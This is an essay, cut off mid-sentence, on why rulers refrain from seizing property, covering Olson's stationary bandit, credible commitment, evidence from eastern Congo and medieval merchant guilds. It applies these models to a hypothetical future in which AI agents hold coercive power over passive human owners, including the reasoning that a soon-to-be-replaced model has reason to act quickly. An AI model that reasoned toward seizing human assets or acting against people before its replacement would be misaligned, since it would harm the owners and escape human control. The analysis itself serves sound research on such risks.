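# Why powerful rulers respect property, and whether AI rulers would

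## Why a ruler who can protect property can also take it

People put work and savings into land, workshops and firms only if they expect to keep a good part of what they earn. In most large societies, that expectation depends on a government with enough soldiers, police and courts to stop thieves and make debtors pay. But a government with that much force could also take the property for itself. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1995) called this the fundamental political dilemma of an economy, and concluded that thriving markets need a government whose power to confiscate property is limited.

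Many rulers have confiscated their subjects' property. Others left it alone for generations even though they had the troops to seize it, and political economists have proposed several explanations for their restraint. Those explanations now matter to a debate about artificial intelligence. If AI agents one day hold most of the power to coerce, and humans still hold the title deeds and shares, would the agents have any reason to respect those property rights? What rulers morally owe to owners is a separate question.

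### Possession and property

A property right is a claim to a thing that its holder can expect others, including the ruler, to respect. Holding the thing without that expectation is mere possession. A family living in a farmhouse during a civil war has only possession if a militia may drive it out next month. The family has reason to sow a crop that ripens this summer, but little reason to plant an orchard, which takes years to bear fruit. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989), a study of seventeenth-century English government, argues that the more likely a sovereign is to alter property rights for his own benefit, the lower the returns investors can expect and the less reason they have to invest.

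The ruler is whoever holds the greatest power to coerce in a territory, whether a person, a group or a set of AI agents. Few rulers can govern alone. A king, for example, needs generals to fight for him and financiers to lend him money. The powerful actors whose agreement keeps a political order in place are its dominant coalition. Expropriation is when those in power take property without the owner's consent or full payment. The crudest method is to send soldiers to seize it, but a government can also cancel its debts or rewrite the law to turn owners into tenants.

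An owner can't simply hold the ruler to the law, because nobody has the power to enforce it against the ruler. If a merchant's customer refuses to pay, the merchant can sue and a judge can order payment. A bailiff can then seize the customer's furniture, backed by the police and ultimately the army. This works because the enforcers are stronger than the debtor. A judge may also rule against a king, but nobody can force the king to pay. Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem*, traces many bad policies to the fact that people in power cannot bind their own future actions, since no outside agency has the force to hold them to a promise. Adding such an agency would not help much, because an enforcer strong enough to discipline the king would itself be the ruler, and owners would have to worry about the enforcer instead.

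Much of economics does not address this problem. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) surveyed the literature and found that mainstream models assume a stable government that enforces property and contracts, and study how people behave under it. Jan Kulveit (2026) makes the same criticism of forecasts of an economy with advanced AI in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. Kulveit points out that a modern property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a corporation, and that enforcing it ultimately depends on the state's monopoly on violence and its willingness to act.

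### What makes a ruler's promise believable

The problem hurts rulers too. A king whom lenders trusted could borrow more, and at lower interest. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, modelled leaders who compete for power and found that an absolute leader, who answers to no third party, can credibly recruit only limited support. Followers suspect that he will not repay them after he wins. So a ruler often benefits from being able to make a credible commitment, which is a promise others can believe because the person making it will later still have a reason to keep it or no way to break it.

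North and Weingast describe two ways a ruler can make a promise to respect property credible. The ruler can keep to the rules year after year until people expect it, or submit to constraints that leave no room for breaking the promise.

A king who borrows money for a year has both the money and the army when the loan comes due. If he wants to borrow again, he has a reason to repay, and in many simple models of repeated dealing that reason is enough. North and Weingast thought it had seldom been enough in practice. Early modern states were often at war, and wars grew more expensive. A king is most tempted to default when he may soon lose his throne, and at that point he cares little about his credit ten years from now.

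Constraints matter at such moments. After 1688 the English Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. But a constitution constrains the powerful only if they prefer to obey it. Since there is no outside enforcer, the arrangement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party with the power to break it does better by keeping it. Even a constitutional king's promises therefore depend on incentives, though these now include the incentives of the people who constrain him.

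### The ruler's arithmetic

Suppose the merchants of a port hold goods worth S to the ruler. If the ruler leaves them alone, they trade and pay customs of r every year. If the ruler seizes the goods, the ruler gains S at once, but yearly income from the next year on is r′, presumably lower than r because merchants have fled or stopped filling their warehouses.

Money next year is worth less to the ruler than money today. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a ruler values next period's income against this period's: at δ = 0.9, a hundred coins next year count for as much as ninety now. Coins two years away count for δ², and so on. Collecting r for ever is therefore worth r + δr + δ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1−δ). Seizure is worth S plus a stream of r′ that starts a year late, or δr′/(1−δ). The ruler respects the merchants' property if

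r/(1−δ) ≥ S + δr′/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by 1−δ and collecting terms gives the patience that restraint requires, so long as S is larger than r′:

δ ≥ (S − r)/(S − r′).

Suppose S = 100, r = 10 and r′ = 0, so that one seizure ends the port's trade. The ruler then abstains only if δ is at least 0.9. At exactly 0.9, future customs are worth 10/0.1 = 100, the same as the goods. A ruler with δ = 0.95 values future customs at 200 and leaves the goods alone. If a losing war lowers that ruler's δ to 0.8, future customs are worth only 50, and the ruler seizes the goods even though nothing about the merchants or the port has changed.

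A ruler's patience protects owners only if taking their property leaves the ruler worse off later. If the port partly survives the seizure, so that r′ = 5, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. If seizure doesn't reduce the ruler's later income, so that r′ = 10, the threshold is 1, and any ruler who discounts the future will seize the port.

Each of the main theories of secure property explains one of these terms or adds a punishment. The economist Mancur Olson explains the gap between r and r′ by the ruler's "encompassing interest", a stake in a society's total income large enough that the ruler loses noticeably when that income falls. Such a ruler has reason to take less so that subjects keep producing. Theories of repeated dealing explain the same gap by what the ruler needs from owners, such as the next loan. Constitutional constraints put S out of reach or make it harder to seize.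 Owners may also defend one another. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, for example, argues that AIs would spare human property for fear that their own would be taken next. When owners defend one another, seizure brings a punishment P, and the right-hand side shrinks to S − P + δr′/(1−δ). In the port example, a punishment worth 60 would lower the necessary δ from 0.9 to 0.75.

Other theories concern whose property is protected. A limited-access order limits violence by reserving valuable privileges, including secure property, for members of the dominant coalition. These privileges yield rents, which are income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use, and members who stand to lose their rents can fight. In an open-access order, anyone who meets impersonal rules may own property, form organisations and compete for power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call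 institutions inclusive if they secure property and opportunity for most people and spread political power widely, and extractive if they do the opposite. Their account relies heavily on the distinction between de jure power, which the law grants, and de facto power, which comes from wealth, numbers, organisation or arms.

### How the question reached AI

The AI version of the problem became an active dispute in December 2025, when the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. They argue that labour and capital have needed each other until now. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so accumulating capital pushed interest rates down and wages up. In their view, that correction stops once robots can do the work. The share of income going to the robots' owners then rises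 towards 100 per cent, and nearly everything ends up with whoever was richest at the transition, or with those heirs who save most and invest best. As a remedy, they favour a steep, internationally coordinated tax on capital.

All of this assumes that the owners keep their property. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises, then listed the unstated ones, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that private property claims hold indefinitely at any scale. He also collected other people's reactions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, compared a human property claim to an index card reading "I OWN YOU" in crayon, which someone waves at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that property had certainly not been robust to changes this large in the past.

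In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit argues that humans control states partly because they do the state's thinking, staff its security forces and can revolt, and that all of these sources of control weaken at roughly the same time as wages do. The essay offers a partial answer: power may come from the ability to destroy as well as from being necessary for production, and that ability might stay widely spread. Kulveit replies, persuasively, that an engineered virus would kill people but leave a state that runs on machines standing, and that if the threat did work, it would give that state a reason to want fewer people at large.

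Still, superior force only makes seizure possible. Whether the stronger party gains by it depends on r, r′, δ and the likely punishment. The sharpest remarks in the dispute don't address these factors, and some of the objections are weaker than they sound. *On owning galaxies*, a LessWrong post from the same dispute, starts from the premise that violence and power always hold up property rights. It concludes that human property will not survive far more powerful AI, and cites the Spanish taking the Aztecs' gold as a precedent. But the premise was just as true of every ruler who left property alone, so it doesn't support the conclusion by itself.

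Trammell and Ho (2026) have since addressed part of the problem in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. They distinguish a legal claim on capital from tangible control of it, and even discuss kill switches with which citizens could shut down machines they own. They also observe that developed countries maintain large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour earns little. That is some comfort, though those people live under governments staffed by other humans. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI captures all physical capital and sets human incomes at will, potentially at zero, but then compares redistribution policies assuming this does not happen.

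### The AI case

The hardest case for the theories is one in which many AI agents hold the means of coercion and do nearly all productive work, while humans keep legal title to land, shares and other assets. The humans are passive owners, people who live on the return from assets and contribute no labour or skill that others need. Assadi described a similar arrangement in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), where he said humans might be "pure rentiers" whom the AIs need not want to hire for anything.

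A small human elite ruling with AI tools would be different. Trammell and Patel mention an elite whose robotic military obeys it whether or not it has popular support, and *On owning galaxies* describes a chief executive whose board tries to remove him after he has aligned an AI to himself. In both examples, humans rule and the machines serve as a better army. A single AI with no rivals is different again. Assadi concedes that it would have no instrumental reason not to seize property, since nobody else would be left to draw a lesson from it.

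Henry Thompson (2025) applies the inequality to AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, and is fairly hopeful even about an AI with no rivals. The AI in the model wants zinc, which humans produce. It can tax them or take everything, but they produce less after it takes everything, so a patient enough AI prefers to tax. Thompson expects the AI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. This result depends on humans producing what the AI wants. In the model, r exceeds r′ because people who keep part of their output go on working, and this reason doesn't apply to passive owners, who do no work.

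Suppose an asset yields 10 a year whoever holds it, and the AI agents tax away 3 of the 10. Respecting the owner is worth 3/(1−δ) to them. Seizing the asset is worth 10/(1−δ), because S is now the value of the whole yield. At δ = 0.9, respecting the owner is worth 30 and seizing the asset is worth 100. At δ = 0.99, the values are 300 and 1,000. Greater patience, which protected the merchants of the port, widens the gap here. A human shareholder would need some other protection, either a loss that the seizure causes elsewhere in the economy or a punishment from somebody able to inflict it.

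## Olson's stationary bandit and the ruler's stake in what subjects produce

The merchants of the port were safe only while robbing them would shrink the ruler's later income. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) explained why a ruler's income usually depends on what subjects produce, and how far that dependence restrains a selfish ruler. His argument started with thieves and assumed no kindness, custom or law.

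### From plunder to taxation

Olson found his example by chance, while reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. They conquered territories with armed bands, taxed the inhabitants heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army against bandits more than most, and defeated the fairly large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. That seemed odd, since Feng robbed them year after year, while White Wolf would soon have moved on.

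A roving bandit has no reason to leave a village any grain, because the next gang will take whatever he spares. So every gang takes all it can carry, the villagers stop growing more than they can hide, and before long there is little to steal. A bandit who conquers the village and keeps other thieves out can expect to collect part of next year's crop, so he has a reason to leave the villagers enough grain to live on while they grow it. He gets more in the long run by taking a regular fraction as tax and letting them keep the rest. He even has a reason to forbid murder, because each killing leaves him with one fewer taxpayer. Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit.

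Olson thought that most governments of large populations began this way. A hunting band of 50 or 100 people can agree to keep the peace because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, someone who helps to establish order bears the whole burden of their own effort but receives only about a millionth of the gain. Olson knew of no large society that had established order by agreement among its individual members.

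### How much a self-interested ruler takes

The stationary bandit's restraint comes from his encompassing interest in the country's income. That stake doesn't make him generous, as an example shows.

Suppose a country would earn 100 a year if nobody taxed it, and its income falls steadily as taxes rise, because people work and invest less when they keep less. Let income be 100(1−t), where t is the tax rate. At a rate of 20 per cent, income is 80 and the ruler collects 16. At 50 per cent, income is 50 and the ruler collects 25. At 80 per cent, income is 20 and the ruler collects 16 again. An autocrat who wants as much money as possible therefore sets the rate at 50 per cent. The subjects keep 25, the ruler gets 25, and the other 50 is never produced.

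Olson believed that the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman emperors all taxed at about the rate that raises the most revenue, or above it. He gave no tax figures for them, so these examples illustrate his theory more than they test it.

The same stake gives the ruler a reason to spend. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, set out the autocrat's problem compactly. The ruler chooses a tax rate T and an amount G to spend on public goods, such as roads, defence and courts, so as to maximise TY − G, where the country's income Y depends on both. Two conditions follow:

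Y + T·∂Y/∂T = 0 and T·∂Y/∂G = 1.

The left-hand condition means that a slightly higher tax rate would bring in no more revenue. The right-hand one means that the last coin spent on public goods brings back exactly one coin in tax. If the tax rate is one half, that last coin has to raise national income by two coins. The ruler will therefore build a bridge that costs 10 and adds 30 to national income, because 15 comes back as tax. The ruler won't build a bridge that costs 10 and adds 15, because it would return only 7.5 in tax, even though the country would gain from it. Olson stated this as a reciprocal rule, in which a ruler who receives a third of any extra income stops spending when the last coin adds three coins to national income.

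Azfar and McGuire list the protection of property as a public good. A self-interested autocrat will pay for judges and police to stop subjects robbing one another, because robbery lowers taxable income. He will also want subjects to believe that he himself won't take more than the usual tax. If they believe this, they have a property right in what remains after tax.

### Rulers who also earn a living

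An autocrat in this model gets money only from taxes. A ruling majority of citizens also earns wages and profits, so a tax that shrinks the economy reduces both its tax base and its own earnings. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, even if it is just as selfish.

In the example, let F be the share of market income that the majority earns. The majority receives all the tax revenue plus its own after-tax earnings, a total of 100(1−t)[t + F(1−t)]. If F is below one half, this total is largest at a tax rate of (1−2F)/(2(1−F)). A poor majority that earns a third of market income therefore sets a tax of one quarter. National income is then 75, and the majority gets 18.75 in tax and 18.75 in after-tax earnings, for a total of 37.5. At the autocrat's rate of one half, it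 would get only 33.3, the same as with no tax.

A majority that earns at least half of market income takes nothing from others. When its share is exactly half (F = ½), the first coin it takes from everybody else lowers national income by two coins, and the majority bears half of that loss. The gain and the loss cancel, and any further tax leaves it worse off. McGuire and Olson call such a group a "super-encompassing" interest, and Azfar and McGuire point out that it treats citizens who have no political power as well as it treats itself.

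By contrast, a lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income bears only 1 per cent of the damage it does. Under Olson's reciprocal rule, it has no reason to stop seeking favours until an extra dollar for its members costs the country $100.

### Short reigns

The argument so far assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, then, ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last fifteen years will collect 150 by leaving it alone, while one who expects to last five will collect only 50 and gains by seizing it now. Olson argued that a ruler gains from seizing any convenient asset whose value exceeds the tax it will yield during the rest of the reign. A ruler with no future therefore has the same incentives as a roving bandit. A ruler who expects to lose power soon also gains by refusing to repay debts and by printing money.

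The danger of losing office has the same effect as impatience. If a king values next year's income at 0.95 of this year's but has a one-in-ten chance of losing the throne before then, his effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. He would therefore seize the goods in the port, since restraint required a discount factor of at least 0.9.

This is why, in Olson's view, subjects could be sincere when they wished the king a long life. It also helps explain hereditary monarchy. The king's eldest son is hardly ever the most talented person for the job, but a king who cares about his heirs looks further ahead, and an agreed heir makes a war over the succession less likely. Absolute rule cannot remove that danger entirely, because anyone powerful enough to install the next ruler on schedule could also depose the present one, so an absolute ruler can't allow such a person to exist.

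Olson concluded that history offers "not even a single example" of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who continuously respected property and contracts. He did not survey the world's dynasties, and the word "absolute" makes the claim hard to refute, since one can usually find some constraint on a king who behaved well. His indirect evidence is better. Capital often flees dictatorships that are short of it for democracies that already have plenty, and people in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. Short reigns alone do not seem to be the problem, because elected leaders often serve shorter terms than autocrats. Olson thought the important thing was that courts and rules of succession outlast the leader.

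### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The best tests of Olson's theory come from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government has been weak since the 1990s and armed groups have repeatedly taken over villages, taxed them, lost them and come back to rob them. Historical kings make poor test cases because they differed in many ways besides how long they expected to rule.

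*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) examines when armed groups settle down. Sánchez de la Sierra's surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, reconstructing with residents what armed groups had done there and at 411 associated mines since 1995. He then used two price shocks that the villages had not caused. In 2000 the announcement of Sony's PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in electronics, and its price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe place for their money. For each mineral, he compared places that had it with places that didn't, before and after its price changed.

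Coltan is harder to hide than gold. A coltan miner may produce 20 kilograms in a day, which porters carry out in sacks, while a gold miner produces a few grams and can swallow them. When coltan became more valuable, armed groups set up at the mines, taxed the ore on the road out and provided protection. A doubling of the price raised an index of these activities by 0.16 standard deviations. When gold became more valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, sold permits to work at the mines and taxed people and markets. The corresponding index of control and protection in those villages rose by 0.33 standard deviations. In both booms, armed groups protected the places where they could collect revenue. But the beginning was often violent. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points as groups fought over the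 mines.

The evidence on whether villagers were better off supports Olson less well. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Villages did better under local or regional militias (by 0.24 standard deviations) and under Congolese army units acting on their own account (by 0.32) than with no stationary bandit. He found no gain under armed groups with outside loyalties, which made up 37 per cent of the cases, although they too taxed and often provided security. A stake in production seems to have been enough to make armed men protect what they taxed, but subjects seem to have gained on balance only if the rulers also had some tie to them or wanted their approval.

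*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a ruler loses its stake in what subjects produce. The FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, controlled most of the Basile chiefdom until 2009. It ran courts and collected about $65 a year from each household, mostly without violence. That year, about 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops drove it out of the villages and into the nearby forest. The Congolese government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so conditions in Basile did not determine its timing. Afterwards the army was spread too thinly to guard the villages, so the rebels could still raid them at night, though they could no longer tax them.

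The share of these villages that the FDLR attacked each year rose from 7 per cent to at least 24 per cent, and pillage accounted for about nine tenths of the increase. An average raid brought in only about $20 per household, less than a third of a year's tax. The raids continued for four or five years. Revenge doesn't explain them well, because the raiders kept spies in the villages but went for richer households and did not single out officials or relatives of chiefs. Other armed groups also did not become more violent in the same places. An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), quotes a former fighter on the same reasoning: "Those who prefer to pillage, it is because they know they cannot stay."

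This is strong evidence that a stake in future production restrains even brutal men. The FDLR grew partly out of the forces that carried out the Rwandan genocide, and it had weak ties to the Congolese population. The study is less informative about patience, because the operation took away all of the rebels' tax income and so can't show how a ruler's behaviour changes as the expected reign shrinks from thirty years to ten. The study also covers only one group in one district and relies partly on villagers' memories.

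### Rulers who want more than money

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are much better than roving ones. In a short Marginal Revolution blog post, *Are stationary bandits better?*, he objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, when Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power or something stranger.

Olson thought that the great harms of autocracy come from rulers' appetite for armies, prestige and territory. All of these take resources, so a ruler who wants power also wants revenue. Stalin fits this rather well. By Olson's account, Stalinist regimes took a larger share of national output for their own purposes than any regime before them. But Stalin did this after abolishing most private property in land and industry. The Soviet state did the investing itself, so it didn't need private investors. Stalin's case therefore counts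 against the idea that wanting revenue leads rulers to respect property. Mao is harder to explain as a ruler seeking revenue, because the Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, which no one trying to maximise tax receipts would have chosen.

Cowen adds that a ruler with a lot at stake may resist liberalisation harder, for fear that richer and freer subjects will overthrow him. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 2001) models this fear. In the model, an elite decides how much to spend on infrastructure, which raises output but also makes it easier for outsiders to organise and take power. The elite stops spending when its share of the extra output equals the cost of the project plus the expected loss from the higher risk of being overthrown. That expected loss is the discount factor times the increase in the chance of being overthrown times the value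 of staying in power.

A larger stake raises the elite's share of any growth, as Olson said, but it also makes power more worth keeping. When the benefits of power are already large, the second effect can outweigh the first, and a ruler with a bigger stake invests less in the country. Patience can also reduce investment, because a patient elite cares more about being overthrown ten years from now. Natural resources discourage investment because they add to the benefits of holding office without raising the return on roads. Skilled workers encourage it because they raise the return on infrastructure. Robinson's "predatory" rulers neglect public goods and need not seize anything, but the same reasoning applies to seizure. A ruler may take property from people who could use it to buy weapons or votes, even if leaving it with them would bring in more tax.

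### Can a majority strip a minority?

The proof that a rich majority takes nothing assumes that everyone pays the same tax rate. *How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023*, a post on the blog Wyclif's Dust, asks why the majority would not tax only the minority, or seize all its assets.

In the earlier example, the country earns 100 without taxes. If the majority and the minority each earn 50 of that and everyone must pay the same tax rate, the majority does best with a rate of zero and keeps its 50. If it can tax the minority alone, and the minority's income falls with the tax as before, it does best with a rate of one half. The minority's income drops to 25, and half of that goes to the majority, which now has 62.5. The country as a whole is poorer by 25. The uniform rate protected the minority because the majority could not tax them without taxing itself. The size of the majority's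 stake would not have been enough to protect them without that rule. Azfar and McGuire mention ethnic majorities in some developing countries that allegedly use the state to extract money from minorities.

Wyclif's Dust explains that a lone dictator is more limited because he cannot farm a million acres himself, so he needs the farmers to stay on the land. But a million and one farmers who dispossess their neighbours can do the work themselves, and might be happy to cultivate two acres each instead of one.

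### When owners' behaviour stops affecting output

AI agents that do nearly all productive work would resemble the million and one farmers. They would already be running any human-owned factory they took over.

Olson's model makes it possible to put this more exactly. Suppose income responds with a constant elasticity ε to the share that owners keep: if that share rises by 1 per cent, income rises by about ε per cent. Income is then proportional to (1−t)^ε, and revenue to t(1−t)^ε. Revenue is highest where

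t = 1/(1+ε).

The earlier example, in which the autocrat took half, is the case ε = 1. The best rate for the ruler is 80 per cent at ε = 0.25, 91 per cent at 0.1 and 99 per cent at 0.01, and it approaches 100 per cent as ε approaches zero. Olson and McGuire did not write about AI, so applying their model to human owners is an inference, though a short one. The ruler left subjects half of their income only because they would otherwise have produced less. Passive owners produce nothing that they could withhold, so the best rate for the ruler is nearly 100 per cent, which is effectively expropriation.

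ε might stay above zero if AI rulers relied on human owners' savings to build new machines, because heavy taxes would then reduce saving and slow growth. This would probably give owners little protection, since the rulers could invest the money they took. They would lose from doing so only if they invested less well than the humans, which is hard to believe of agents that do nearly all the other work. Owners might also move assets beyond the rulers' reach, but that would help only as long as the rulers of some other territory treated owners better.

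McGuire and Olson's result about majorities looks more hopeful. AI agents as a group might earn most of the economy's income, which would make them a super-encompassing interest that spares the powerless. For this to protect humans, the agents would have to earn their income under the same rules as humans and respond to taxes as human workers do, by producing less when they keep less. They would also have to be unable to tax humans separately, which seems the condition least likely to hold. A government that can tell one ethnic group from another can tax them differently, and telling a human shareholder from an AI agent should be at least as easy. Humans would be better protected if the agents had some reason to keep a single set of rules for all owners.

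### How far ahead would AI rulers look?

Thompson is among those who think AI agents would be exceptionally patient rulers. An agent that expects to exist in two hundred years has a reason to care about the harvest in a hundred years. It also needs no heir and doesn't have to fear an ordinary succession crisis.

The opposite view starts from the fact that developers now commonly replace a leading model within a year or so. A model that expects to be switched off within a year is like Olson's ruler who is only trying to survive the next year, so if it wants to do anything with property, it has to act soon.

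Which view is right depends more on the agent's goals than on how long it runs. Olson's kings were mortal too, and looked further ahead if they cared about their sons. A model whose successor will pursue the same goals is like a king with an heir he trusts, so a series of models could plan far ahead even if each were quickly replaced. If its successor will have different goals, a model has less reason to plan beyond its own replacement. Rivalry among agents could also shorten their horizons. Olson noted that when war makes boundaries uncertain, a ruler's horizon for any given piece of territory shrinks, even if he is confident of ruling somewhere. AI agents competing for control of the same data centres could be in that position, however long they expected to last.

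An AI ruler's patience matters less for passive human owners, since it alone gives the ruler no reason to spare them. Patience would help them only if seizing their property brought a penalty years later.

### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their subjects' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual example is a country that relies on oil revenue. Many of them have grown more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation, which follows from Olson, is that a government gains little by raising its people's output if it doesn't depend on that output.

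Some writers on AI expect the same thing on a larger scale and call it the "intelligence curse". They argue that powerful states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, or can threaten those in power. Taxes on company profits are a small part of what most rich states collect, about 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country in 2022, and much of the rest comes from people's work and spending. If AI did the work, the money would come from AI companies. The state would then lose its financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents still preferred human teachers.

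The same pattern appears on a small scale in eastern Congo. When the coltan price rose and armed groups could support themselves by taxing sacks of ore, they dismantled the courts and tax offices they had been running in nearby villages. Sánchez de la Sierra calls this an administration resource curse. The gold boom had the opposite effect, because the groups could not tax gold directly and needed the villagers' taxes.

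Oil money does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per head a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers think they face, since a ruler who fears the population may spend money to keep it quiet. Norway had an elected parliament long before it found oil in the late 1960s, so voters could remove any government that kept the proceeds for itself. The governments of Oman and Norway did not need their people's output to get the oil money, but they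 had to worry that the people would revolt or vote them out. Humans would lose much of that power if AI agents staffed the army and the state.

Oil states are an imperfect comparison when it comes to property. The state usually owns the oil already, and its citizens mostly own houses, shops and savings, which are worth so little next to the oil that a rich government may not bother to take them. In the AI case, humans would hold title to the data centres, the robots and the land under them, which would be the main source of income. Their position would be closer to that of the foreign companies that once owned oil concessions. Mexico nationalised those companies' holdings in 1938 and Iraq took over its largest concession in 1972, and both countries kept producing oil after the owners had gone.

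## Rulers who need loans, trade or labour from the owners

A ruler has a reason to spare people whose future trade, loans or work is worth more to him than what they own today, even if he cares little about the country's total income. If a medieval king seized a foreign merchant's cargo and the merchant stayed away, the king lost the toll on every later cargo, and he could not make the voyages himself. By contrast, Mexico could take over foreign oil companies because it could run the wells without them.

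How well a ruler's need for loans, trade or labour protects owners depends on whether the owners can act together and whether the ruler can replace them. Much of the evidence on both points concerns medieval merchants and moneylenders.

### Why one merchant's boycott fails

In or shortly before 1241, after a quarrel over an unpaid loan, English traders in Boston, England, beat the Flemish merchants there, put six of them in the stocks and took their silver cups. The economic historian Avner Greif recounts the attack in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. About forty years later, King Edward I complained that poor protection was keeping many foreign merchants away and harming the whole kingdom.

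A merchant whom a ruler robs or fails to protect can refuse to come back, and the ruler then loses his tolls. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a model of repeated dealing to explain why medieval merchants needed guilds as well as this threat. In the model, a town charges a toll on trade and spends part of it on protecting the traders. Each extra merchant adds less trade than the one before. Once trade has grown to its most efficient level, the last merchant adds almost none, because the others would do nearly all of his business if he left, so the town would lose little in tolls by driving him away.

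Suppose 1,000 merchants bring 100,000 coins' worth of trade a year. The town takes 10 per cent and spends half of that on protection, so it keeps 5,000 coins. Suppose also that the share of trade lost is the square of the share of merchants who leave. If half of them leave, trade falls by a quarter, but if one in a hundred leaves, it falls by only a ten-thousandth. The town's discount factor is 0.6, as it might be during a war, so losing one coin every year, starting next year, is as bad for the town as losing 1.5 coins today.

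If the town stops protecting one merchant, it saves 5 coins. His departure costs the town less than a hundredth of a coin, even counting all future years. If nine friends hear about it and leave with him, the cost rises to 0.75 coins, still well below the 5 saved.

A more patient ruler would not solve this problem. Let f(x) be the value of trade with x merchants, τ the toll rate and c the rate spent on protection. Neglecting a small share of the merchants saves the town an amount proportional to c·f(x) now, and costs it an amount proportional to

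δ/(1−δ) · (τ−c) · x · f′(x)

later. At the efficient level of trade, f′(x) is zero, so the later cost vanishes whatever the value of δ.

An embargo by everyone is different. The town then loses its whole 5,000 a year, worth 7,500 today, which is more than the 5,000 it could save by neglecting all of its merchants at once. In general, the threat of a full embargo is enough if

c ≤ δ/(1−δ) · (τ−c).

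In the example, this holds for any discount factor of at least one half. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on a group of Jewish traders from 5 to 10 per cent. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he removed the increase after a year.

### What held an embargo together

An embargo becomes harder to maintain as it starts to work. Suppose the town cheats half of its merchants by neglecting them, which saves it 2,500 coins, and the merchants call an embargo in response. With hardly anyone trading, each merchant who comes back is worth a good deal to the town, so it has reason to treat him well. If the 500 merchants it did not cheat return for that reason, trade recovers to 75,000. The embargo then costs the town only 1,875 coins, less than it saved by cheating the others.

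Towns tried to exploit this weakness. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an alliance of German trading towns, declared an embargo on Bruges, and Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break it. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

According to Greif, a guild needed reliable news of abuses, officers who could call and lift an embargo, and some way to punish members who ignored it. Many guilds had exclusive trading privileges in their home towns, so a merchant had a lot to lose if he was expelled. Genoa policed its own citizens closely. After the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese in 1340, Genoa banned trade there. When the merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and came home through Tabriz, his father had to justify the detour to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board excused Tommaso because he had carried no merchandise.

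Bruges provides the most useful comparison. German merchants set up an office there in the 1250s, but its officers had no power over members who returned to their home towns. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign traders moved their business to nearby Aardenburg, and two years later Bruges made a new agreement with them. The city kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored those it made to the Germans. The German towns then learned to discipline one another. When Bremen refused to join an embargo on Norway in 1284, the others shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans embargoed Bruges on their own, and this time the city respected the charters it agreed with them.

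The Italians and Spaniards may have mattered more to Bruges's trade in 1282. But that difference doesn't explain as easily why the Germans' own treatment improved once they could enforce an embargo. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) agree that merchants needed an organisation but dispute one part of the theory. In their version of the model, a guild has to be able to restrict its membership, but it doesn't have to punish members who break an embargo.

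### Lenders whom the king could replace

Even a perfect embargo is useless if someone else can supply what the owners withhold. In the port example, the merchants' goods were worth 100, they paid 10 a year in customs, and the ruler needed a discount factor of 0.9 to leave them alone. That assumed that robbing them would end the port's trade. Suppose instead that foreign ships would take over most of the business and pay 8 a year. The ruler now needs

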